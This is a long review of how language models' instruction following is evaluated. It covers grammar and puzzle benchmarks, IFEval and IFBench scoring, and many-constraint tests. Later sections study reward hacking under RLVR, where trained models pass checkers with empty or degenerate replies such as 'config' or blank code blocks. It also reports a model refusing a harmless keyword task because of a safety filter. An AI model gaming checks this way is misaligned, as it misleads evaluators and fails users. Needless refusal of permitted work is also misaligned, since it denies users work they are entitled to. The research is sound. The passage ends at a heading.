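A model that has seen a test item during training may remember the answer instead of working it out. Generated benchmarks protect against this because researchers can produce new items whenever they need them. Petty and colleagues prove that with n placeholders and t symbols there are at least 2^(n³ + nt − 2n) different grammars. They start from a grammar of 2n rules in which every placeholder is usable, then add any selection of the other possible rules. Five placeholders and five symbols give at least 2^140, or about 10^42, grammars, each with a huge number of possible strings.

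Newly generated grammars will not be in a model's existing training data, but the method for checking a string against a grammar probably is. Textbooks explain it, and Petty and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably learned it in training. A high score would therefore show that a model can apply a known method to a new case. The published set of 200 grammars can also end up in later training data, so evaluators need to keep generating new ones.

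RELIC is meant as a proxy for messier tasks, including instruction following. As evidence, Petty and colleagues compare the length of the longest strings each model could classify reliably with its scores on other benchmarks. They report that these lengths broadly correlate with scores on IFEval, the benchmark of requests with checkable constraints.

The correlation between RELIC and IFEval is weak evidence because it rests on at most eight models. If the correlation were 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval for eight models would run from about 0.2 to 0.96. The models also range from a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to o3, and stronger models do better on almost any test. RELIC also correlates with MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which test knowledge and reasoning, so its correlation with IFEval may reflect general ability rather than instruction following specifically.

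### Grammar tests on newer models

RELIC tested models from spring 2025. In a follow-up, *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave GPT-5 a grammar for two invented languages and asked it to translate sentences from one to the other. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew from 25 rules towards 10,000. Changing the word order made little difference. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the supplied vocabulary, inventing a word or leaving one untranslated. This suggests that GPT-5 had more trouble finding the right rule in a long list than applying it.

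Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, used grammars for small programming languages that steer a robot around a grid. They replaced familiar keywords such as "loop" with meaningless ones such as "v_xkqm" and nested the commands up to ten levels deep. When asked to judge whether a program was valid, Qwen3-235B was right 92% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 86% and GPT-5.2 75%.

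Writing programs was harder. Li and colleagues gave the models step-by-step instructions in English and checked whether the resulting programs obeyed the grammar, left the robot in the right state, and matched the structure of the instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model, met these criteria in 68.5%, 60.0% and 39.5% of cases, respectively. GPT-5-mini got the robot to the right state in 60.5% of cases but matched the structure in only 6.0%. A pass rate based only on the robot's final state would not have shown that difference.

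Li and colleagues also conclude that models rely heavily on familiar keywords, but their evidence is weak. In the one direct comparison, the model Mimo-V2-flash wrote valid programs 24.5% of the time with ordinary keywords and 21.5% with meaningless ones. With 200 programs in each condition, the gap could easily be due to chance.

In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 115 tasks that range from regular languages to ones that require a full computer. Accuracy fell as the languages became more complex. Models kept improving when they computed for longer, with no clear ceiling, but reliable performance would have required an extreme amount of computation. These three studies all find that accuracy falls with complexity, but the failure points they report are probably out of date because OpenAI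 has since moved from GPT-5.2 to the GPT-6 series.

### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

A model that applies a grammar has to work out which rules to use and in what order. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) removed that part of the work in one experiment by putting the solution algorithm in the prompt. The paper set off a long dispute about what the models' failures mean.

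One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. A program replayed and checked every move each model listed. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to reason less, as the models in RELIC did.

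Accuracy collapsed at about the same problem size even when Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the algorithm. They found this striking because carrying out a given procedure should take much less work than discovering one. They saw it as a sign that the models were limited in following logical steps.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its two main objections is that long solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 disks, and the original experiments used more. Models might also stop before they reach the limit. In a replication that Lawsen cites, one model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

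Lawsen's other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The checker recorded every answer in these cases as a failure, even if the model correctly recognized that the puzzle was impossible.

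In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, but stood by their conclusions. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before any output limit. In River Crossing, models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Lawsen also concedes in the comment that most models collapsed well below the puzzle size at which they would have reached the output limit.

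*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models and found no responses that were cut off. This is evidence against a hard output limit as the explanation, though a model could still have shortened its answer before reaching a limit.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, and reports very high accuracy in a small trial. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, whereas Shojaee and colleagues had supplied the algorithm in their experiment and were testing whether models could carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues also argue that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that allowing tools would have defeated the purpose of the test.

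River Crossing is the clearest example of how an exact checker can produce misleading results. The program applied the puzzle's rules correctly, but no list of moves could have satisfied them, so it was a mistake to count the result as a failure of reasoning. An incomplete list of moves is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost track, run out of room or left out the rest as obvious. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to confirm that each puzzle has a solution, record whether the response was cut off and find the first wrong move.

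### Carrying out a long plan

Even the well-founded Hanoi failures need not mean that the models misunderstood the algorithm. A model that got one move in 40 wrong and never corrected itself would complete a 255-move solution only about once in 600 attempts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this in general terms. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. The number of steps H that it can complete with a success rate s is therefore

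H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99.9%, it can complete about 693 steps at the same success rate. An accuracy gain that looks negligible on a test of single steps therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

To measure execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

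The errors also became more frequent as the task went on. Long inputs might explain this, or the models might have been reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history, keeping its length the same and varying how many of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long inputs better but remained sensitive to earlier errors. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

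Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. When reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the puzzle failures were also failures of execution. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a version of the Tower of Hanoi that uses randomly labeled disks, so a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as it had for Shojaee and colleagues, but it followed the curve expected from an accumulation of small random errors.

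By the definition used here, a model that understands a procedure but makes a mistake at step 40 has still failed to follow the instruction. A clearer description would not help it, but reasoning, checking or splitting up the work might. Using addition also makes the test easier, because the numbers can be added in any order and there is only one sensible plan. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

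More recent models can carry out stricter procedures. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one language model directed the calculation of an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, while another did the individual operations. Each step depends on the one before, so a single error would make the result wrong. The two models computed the whole hash without a conventional program supplying any of the values. The work was divided into many separate calls, so this does not show that one model could do it in a single response. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on block-stacking puzzles, another task on which Shojaee and colleagues saw performance collapse.

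Access to tools does not guarantee exact execution. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 could read the source code of a small programming language and had to predict, step by step, how programs in it would run. Claude wrote its own version of the language and used it to predict the steps, but still got some of the 996 steps wrong.

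### Impossible problems on purpose

The impossible River Crossing puzzles were included by accident, but Yang and Wang (2026) included impossible problems deliberately in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. Their program generated engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, with loads and speeds set at known distances above or below the collapse limit. Two independent methods confirmed each limit. The models had to calculate several quantities and label the answer "solved" or "cannot solve". In separate questions, they had to calculate the limit.

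In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, some of which were only 0.01% over the limit, and none of the 70 possible ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main set, although it calculated the limit correctly in all ten separate questions. Some of its answers stated that the load was beyond the point of collapse but were still labelled "solved".

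The label may be part of the problem, because for the beams it covered four quantities, three of which still had valid values after a collapse. Yang and Wang tried a clearer rule for when to decline and a separate label for each quantity. Both changes increased rejections on the original beams, but not consistently on new designs. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible new design and accepted every possible one. It could evidently judge feasibility, but did not reliably do so as part of a longer task.

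Yang and Wang also recorded missing answers, which affect how to interpret Gemini 4 Argon's result. The model rejected only 3 of the 20 impossible beams, but it accepted only 2. It gave no answer for the other 15, 10 because it reached the 45-minute time limit and 5 because of errors in the software that ran the test.

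## Natural requests with constraints that a program can check

People usually ask chatbots for essays, emails and explanations. Few ask them to test a string against a grammar or list 255 moves of a puzzle. IFEval uses the more common kind of request, which has no single correct answer, but scores only the constraints added to it.

### How IFEval scores a response

IFEval's 25 types of constraint mostly concern keywords, length, format, letter case and punctuation. A prompt might ask for a title in double angle brackets, a response entirely in lower case, or two different answers separated by six asterisks. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three constraints to each request and varied how each type of constraint was worded. With a fixed wording, they could not have told whether a model was good at following an instruction or only at responding to a particular phrase.

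Each type of constraint has its own checker, which takes as input the response and the details of the constraint, such as a word limit. Strict scoring runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it.

Strict scoring fails some responses that most people would accept, such as the email with its last sentence in bold. Zhou and colleagues therefore added loose scoring, which also checks the response after removing the asterisks used for bold and italics, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these. This gives eight versions of each response, including the original, and the response passes if any of them does.

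Loose scoring, by contrast, can pass a response that breaks an instruction. If a model writes 500 words where the limit is 487, and the last line has 20 words, removing that line leaves 480, so the response passes even though the user would receive all 500. For GPT-4 in 2023, loose scoring changed the result on 13 prompts, raising the score from 76.9% to 79.3%.

IFEval also reports both prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint, and constraint-level accuracy, the share of all constraints met. For example, if three prompts contain one, two and three constraints and a model misses one of the six, its prompt-level accuracy is 66.7% (two of three prompts) and its constraint-level accuracy is 83.3% (five of six constraints).

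If the model misses a second constraint, constraint-level accuracy falls to 66.7% wherever the miss occurs. Prompt-level accuracy stays at 66.7% if both misses are in the same prompt and falls to 33.3% if they are in different ones. Comparing the two scores gives some idea of whether misses cluster in the same prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports both for a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which passed 380 of the 541 prompts and met 647 of their 834 constraints. The 187 missed constraints were spread over 161 failed prompts, so at least 135 of those prompts missed only one constraint.

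### New constraints in IFBench

Developers have known IFEval's 25 types since 2023, and many train their models on similar constraints. By 2025, even some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked whether such models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the types they had practised. They wrote 58 new types for a benchmark called IFBench. (An unrelated benchmark from 2025, which tests models that score other models' responses, has the same name.)

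Some of the new constraint types came from people who described constraints they had tried with chatbots. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying, including one that requires twice as many statements as questions. They attached the constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Human annotators then checked that each constraint made sense for its request. The final set has 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints.

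Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular constraints without gaining a skill that carries over to other constraints. But the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so the low scores could come from either difficulty or unfamiliarity, as with Hard RegSet.

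Their training experiments give better evidence, because they vary the training and keep the test the same. In one, the researchers trained a model on 29 new constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. The IFEval score was highest when training included all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on that number.

Another experiment varied only the numbers in the constraints. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range from the test scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range. Someone who understood "at most N sentences" would not need to practise each range separately. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

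### Training with checkers as rewards

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried to improve performance on unseen constraints through RLVR. They added up to six constraints to each of tens of thousands of requests, drawing on their 29 training types and IFEval's 25, and excluded combinations known to conflict. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, the checkers scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. None of IFBench's 58 types appeared in training.

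The table shows the scores before and after, in percent. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants, so Pyatkin and colleagues could not score them beforehand.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
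| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 (base) | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives IFBench scores about one point higher for Tülu and the Qwen base model.) The gains on IFBench show that training on one set of constraints helps models follow others. But an LLM judge rated the trained Tülu model's responses lower as answers to the underlying requests.

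Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

The base models ended up better at unseen constraints than the corresponding assistants. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to reasoning before answering, which their prompt format for the base models encouraged. But the base models also started without any assistant training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

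The researchers also compared this kind of reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts out of 300. Reinforcement learning's large advantage on familiar constraints almost disappeared on new ones, which fits the claim that models can learn particular types of constraint without learning much about constraints in general.

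IFBench has a second version in which the model first answers the plain request and then has to rewrite its answer to meet a constraint. After training on ordinary single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on this version and 45.9% on the usual one, apparently because it could handle the request and the constraint separately. The model trained from the Qwen base scored lower on the two-stage version (50.0%) than on the usual one (55.8%).

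### Whether the scores still separate leading models

IFBench stopped separating the strongest models within about a year. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped it from its main index for this reason. In autumn 2026, the highest scores on the company's *IFBench Benchmark* page were 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3.

A gap of 0.4 points amounts to about one prompt. *ComplexIF* (2026) calculates that with 300 prompts, a score near 45% is uncertain by about 5.6 points in either direction. The same calculation gives about four points for a score near 83%. The ranking at the top of IFBench also differs from rankings on broader tests. In June, MiniMax-M3 scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55, neither of which is in IFBench's top three.

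The higher scores show that current models can meet IFBench's constraints, but not whether they have become better at following constraints in general. Pyatkin and colleagues published the new constraint types and their checkers, so developers have been able to train models on them, as they did with IFEval.

Both benchmarks are still useful for smaller models, whose scores leave more room for improvement. The further-trained Qwen model that passed 70.2% of IFEval's prompts comes from a November 2026 comparison of training methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an October report on a model small enough to run on a personal device, includes IFBench. The report counts 294 tasks instead of 300, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

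### What to expect as constraints accumulate

IFEval and IFBench put at most three constraints in a prompt, but people who build products on language models often write much longer lists. A model will meet all the constraints less often as the list grows, because it has more chances to fail. The formula that Sinha and colleagues used for the steps of a long task gives a baseline. If failures are independent, a model that meets each constraint with probability p meets all n with probability p^n. With p = 0.95, it meets all of ten constraints about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

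A falling prompt-level score therefore doesn't show that constraints interfere with each other. To look for interference, researchers have to compare the score with this baseline, and the result depends on whether they measure p on constraints given alone or together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) presents ManyIFEval, which puts up to ten IFEval-style constraints in a prompt. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o met 94% of constraints given alone and 85% of those given ten at a time, and met all ten in 21% of responses.

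If each constraint had stayed as easy as it was alone, GPT-4o would have met all ten about 54% of the time (0.94^10). But the longer list made each constraint harder to meet, lowering the success rate for each to 85%. At that rate, the model would meet all ten about 20% of the time (0.85^10), almost exactly the observed figure. With ten constraints, missing one therefore seems to have had little effect on whether the model missed another.

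Scores above the baseline mean that successes and failures cluster, which can happen even when the constraints don't affect each other. Suppose every prompt in a benchmark has ten constraints. On half the prompts, the model always meets all ten, and on the other half it has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one. It meets 90% of individual constraints on average, so the formula predicts that it will meet all ten on 35% of prompts. It actually does so on 55%, because it succeeds on all of the easy half and about 11% of the rest.

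Pooling results from different models has the same effect. Across the fifteen models that Vasileva tested, responses to prompts with eight constraints met 40.7% of the individual constraints. If each constraint were met independently at that rate, less than 0.1% of responses would meet all eight, but 5.7% did. Some models were much stronger than others, and a strong model can meet all eight far more often than the average rate would suggest.

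Vasileva avoided this problem by separately calculating, for each model and list length, how often pairs of constraints failed together. The average correlation was only 0.07, so failures were nearly independent. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, one constraint required a certain number of sentences, and another required the first letters of the sentences to spell a word. A model that wrote the wrong number of sentences failed both, so the correlation for this pair was 0.50.

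Another of Vasileva's comparisons is less convincing. It predicts success on a prompt from the average pass rates of its constraints, and models beat the prediction by 26 percentage points on prompts with one constraint. A single constraint has nothing to interact with, so the difference must come from the averages, which include the lower pass rates from longer lists of constraints.

Repeated attempts at the same prompt are not independent either. When Vasileva gave GPT-5.2 five attempts and counted the best one, the model often repeated the same failure, and its success rate rose by at most 22 points, compared with the 53 points expected if the attempts had been independent.

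### Hundreds of keywords

Average pass rates also depend on which constraints are on the list. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o always followed instructions to include a title or avoid commas, but produced an exact number of characters only 62% of the time. Two prompts with the same number of constraints can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, largely removed this problem by using a single type of constraint. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. As Kutomanov describes, they balanced each list by how hard the words were to include, and used five random lists at each length.

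Meeting every constraint is impractical to require with lists this long. A model would need to include each word with a probability of about 99.86% to have an even chance of including all 500. IFScale therefore reports the share of words included. This share would stay level as the list grew if longer lists did not make each word harder to include.

Accuracy fell for every model as the list of required words grew. With 500 words, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalyzed the published responses, which cover 24 combinations of model and settings, and found that between about 7% and 69% of the words were included at that length. Kutomanov summarizes three patterns of decline. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined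 steadily. GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early on. With lists of about 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to omit words near the end than near the beginning, but this difference disappeared with the longest lists.

These results are out of date. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test for its article *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. Three of the original models gave curves similar to those from 2025, but newer models included 100% of the words on 500-word lists, so Arize made the lists longer. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when lists reached about 750 words and left out nearly half at 2,000.

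Models failed on the longest lists in several ways besides omitting words. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused to respond, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, while GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical. All of these failures lower the share of words included, but only some suggest that the model lost track of the list.

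In Vasileva's test, once prompts had seven constraints, GPT-5.5 met all of them on fewer than half of the prompts. Including 99% of 5,000 words is a different standard, since it allows 50 omissions, but the kinds of constraint also differ. A model can include a keyword wherever it is convenient. Vasileva's constraints also include exact word counts, sentences in order of length and letters to avoid throughout. As the number of constraints grew, compliance fell twice as fast on average for those on structure as for those on individual words. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends heavily on what the instructions are.

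### What else changes with the number of constraints

Constraints can conflict, and conflicts become more likely as the list grows. A response cannot include the word "telephone" and avoid the letter e. Other combinations are possible but awkward, such as covering several topics in a very short response. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) measured the tension between instructions in prompts containing up to ten. They found that this tension grew with the number of instructions and was an important factor in the decline of models' scores.

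Researchers can filter out impossible combinations of constraints, but this changes what they are testing. Vasileva's program rejected about 32% of random combinations of four constraints and about 98% of combinations of twelve. The long lists that remain contain constraints that happen to be compatible, so they differ from the short lists in more than length.

Even compatible constraints apply to the same text, so each one leaves fewer ways to satisfy the others. IFScale also has this problem. Listing 500 words is trivial, but IFScale rejects plain lists, so the model has to fit all the words into one coherent report. Kutomanov argues that a lower score on such tests may reflect a harder writing task as well as a limited ability to keep track of instructions.

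Kutomanov's own test removes the overlap. The model copies a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. Each rule affects only its own words, so following one never makes another harder to follow. Across more than 640,000 replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to about 18 rules. This design measures load more cleanly, but it replaces the natural request with a fully artificial task.

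Output limits can also affect rankings. Vasileva found that raising Claude 4.7 Opus's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second. A ranking based on the lower limit would have reflected the test settings more than the model's ability to follow instructions.

### Responses that pass or fail for the wrong reason

The program first has to determine which text counts as the answer. Vasileva asked models to put their answers between tags so that the program would ignore any notes or reasoning outside them. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. When tags were missing, the program scored everything, including text the model might not have intended as part of the answer. Leaving out the tags breaks an instruction, but it can also make the model appear to have broken other constraints.

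Checkers also pass responses that don't serve the purpose of an instruction. One of Vasileva's constraints required a certain number of code blocks. In 82.4% of the responses that passed, models wrote the block markers with nothing between them. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%. The rule did not require any code inside the blocks, but a person who asked for examples in code blocks would consider such a response useless. Being strict about exact wording or using more prompts does not prevent this kind of error, so someone has to read a sample of the passing responses as well as the failures.

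Another problem, as *LIFT* (2026) points out, is that IFEval and IFBench check every constraint against the whole response. Real instructions often apply to only part of it, as with Mittal's three dog names. *LIFT* adds constraints on specified parts of the response and constraints on content.

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only constraints that a program can verify, while many that people use have no easily verifiable answer. They also concede that their constraints may sometimes seem unnatural or contrived. For example, few people care about keeping a fixed ratio of questions to statements, even though it is easy to check. A user is more likely to want an explanation that a beginner can understand or an apology that does not sound defensive. Tests such as AdvancedIF cover more of these requests by using rubrics.

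The fixed wording of the prompts leaves out something as well, since scores on IFEval can drop when the same request is phrased differently.

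## Responses that satisfy the checker but do not answer the request

One IFBench prompt contains a short Python function and asks for an explanation that repeats no word more than five times. A model trained with RLVR replied "config", and the checker passed it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares this reply with the same model's reply before RLVR, a three-sentence explanation that also met the constraint. An LLM judge gave the explanation 7 out of 10 and "config" 1 out of 10, so the training made the answer much worse without improving compliance with the constraint.

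Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed it when they introduced IFBench. In one of their examples, the model had to find the price at which a flower shop makes the most profit, using at least 972 words and certain keywords. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold, over and over, and never mentioned flowers. Their Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary chat requests, also fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training.

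### Leading models on IFBench

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in leading models. They measured constraint satisfaction on IFBench with the checker and had three LLM judges rate response quality. Models could get full credit from the checker for responses with little substance, which the benchmark's usual score would not reveal.

The researchers also gave the models the same requests without the constraints. If a model answers the plain request well and the constrained one badly, something about adding the constraint must be responsible, because the good answer shows that the model has the knowledge and that the request is clear enough to answer.

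The comparison does not show that a better response was possible. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Any recipe written that way will be poor, and a model that ignores the constraint may serve the user better. The low quality in such cases is partly due to the prompt. The Python example is different because the original model had already written a good explanation that met the constraint.

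### Before and after training

To see whether training causes the problem, Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Each pair had one checkpoint from before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and one from after. Constraint satisfaction was higher after RLVR, but response quality was lower. Developers often change several things in one stage of training, so these pairs cannot show that the constraint checkers caused the drop in quality.

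The researchers therefore trained their own models in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. They used the 95,373 training prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released. On average, RLVR raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Low ratings may have an innocent explanation. The judge rates each response as an answer to the request alone, so a response that obeys a strange constraint may get a low rating even if the model did its best. One prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list that uses "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four terms but left out the markers. After RLVR, the model wrote the markers and the four terms but no definitions. When responses went from failing the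 check to passing it, as in this example, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points.

Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. The constraints alone therefore don't explain the drop, since the model had met the same ones before training with better answers.

Constraint satisfaction rose most and quality fell most for constraints on individual words, which were the hardest for the original models. The responses also became much shorter.

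### What the checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. A good model should favour responses that are likely given both the request and the constraint. Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The first term, p(c | y, x), is the probability that the response meets the constraint. It is 1 or 0 because the checker returns either pass or fail. The second term, p(y | x), is the probability of the response given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

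The checker's reward depends on whether a response meets the constraint, not on whether it answers the request. Suppose a user asks what a function does, under a constraint that restricts repeated words. The reply "config" and a three-sentence explanation that meets the constraint earn the same reward, although only the explanation is a plausible answer. Short replies also have fewer chances to repeat a word, so training that rewards only passing the check will tend to favour them.

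RLVR usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Strengthening this penalty can protect the quality of the answers, but it can do so by preventing nearly all of the learning. When Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's original quality score of 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

### Rewarding likely responses

The missing term is easy to estimate because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its input. Yoon and colleagues give the original model the request without the constraint, then compute the average log probability it assigns to the tokens in the trained model's response.

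Averaging matters because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token. A poor reply of 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −5 has a total of −50, while a good reply of 100 tokens with an average of −1.25 has a total of −125, so the poor reply is far more probable as a whole. The average corrects for length, but it is no longer the p(y | x) in the formula, so Bayes' rule motivates the method but doesn't prove it correct.

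Adding the average likelihood to the reward failed because Qwen3-1.7B learned to exploit the new reward too. It wrote long, repetitive responses, since repeated text is easy to predict. Only 17.7% of its two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71.3% for the original model.

The researchers' solution, CALIF, rewards a response for being about as likely as a normal answer. Before training, the original model answers each request with and without the constraint. The average likelihoods of these two sets of answers, given the request without the constraint, set a lower and an upper limit. During training, a response that passes the checker earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between these limits. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench under each reward.

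| Reward used in training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality (out of 10) | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
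| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

An average of −1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token. With the checker alone, the typical probability fell to 0.3%, so the original model would hardly ever have produced such responses to the plain request. Rewarding likelihood directly raised that probability to 51%. The table also shows that responses become short and odd without the lower limit, and long and predictable without the upper one.

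Across the five settings, CALIF averaged 34.64% for constraint satisfaction and 4.59 for quality. Quality was slightly above its starting point of 4.51, but CALIF kept only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction from ordinary RLVR. Some of the passes it lost were presumably empty responses like "config", though the averages don't show how many.

Pyatkin and colleagues had tried a different correction, with a similar trade-off. They added a reward model, a separate model trained on preferences between responses, to rate the quality of each response that passed the checkers. Their Tülu model then scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its original 33.5, but its IFBench score rose to only about 30%, compared with 44.6% when they used checkers alone.

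Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF, which needs no second model, with a bonus for responses that an LLM judge rated highly. With the stronger of two judges, the bonus gave Tülu a higher quality score than CALIF did (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89% against 29.78%). The judge used the same grading prompt as the final evaluation, which gave the bonus an advantage on quality.

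Developers may not need a checker for this kind of training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on preferences from an LLM judge. Preference training alone matched checker-based reinforcement learning on IFEval and came within two points of it on Multi-IF, which extends such tests to multi-turn conversations.

### Is the loss of quality real?

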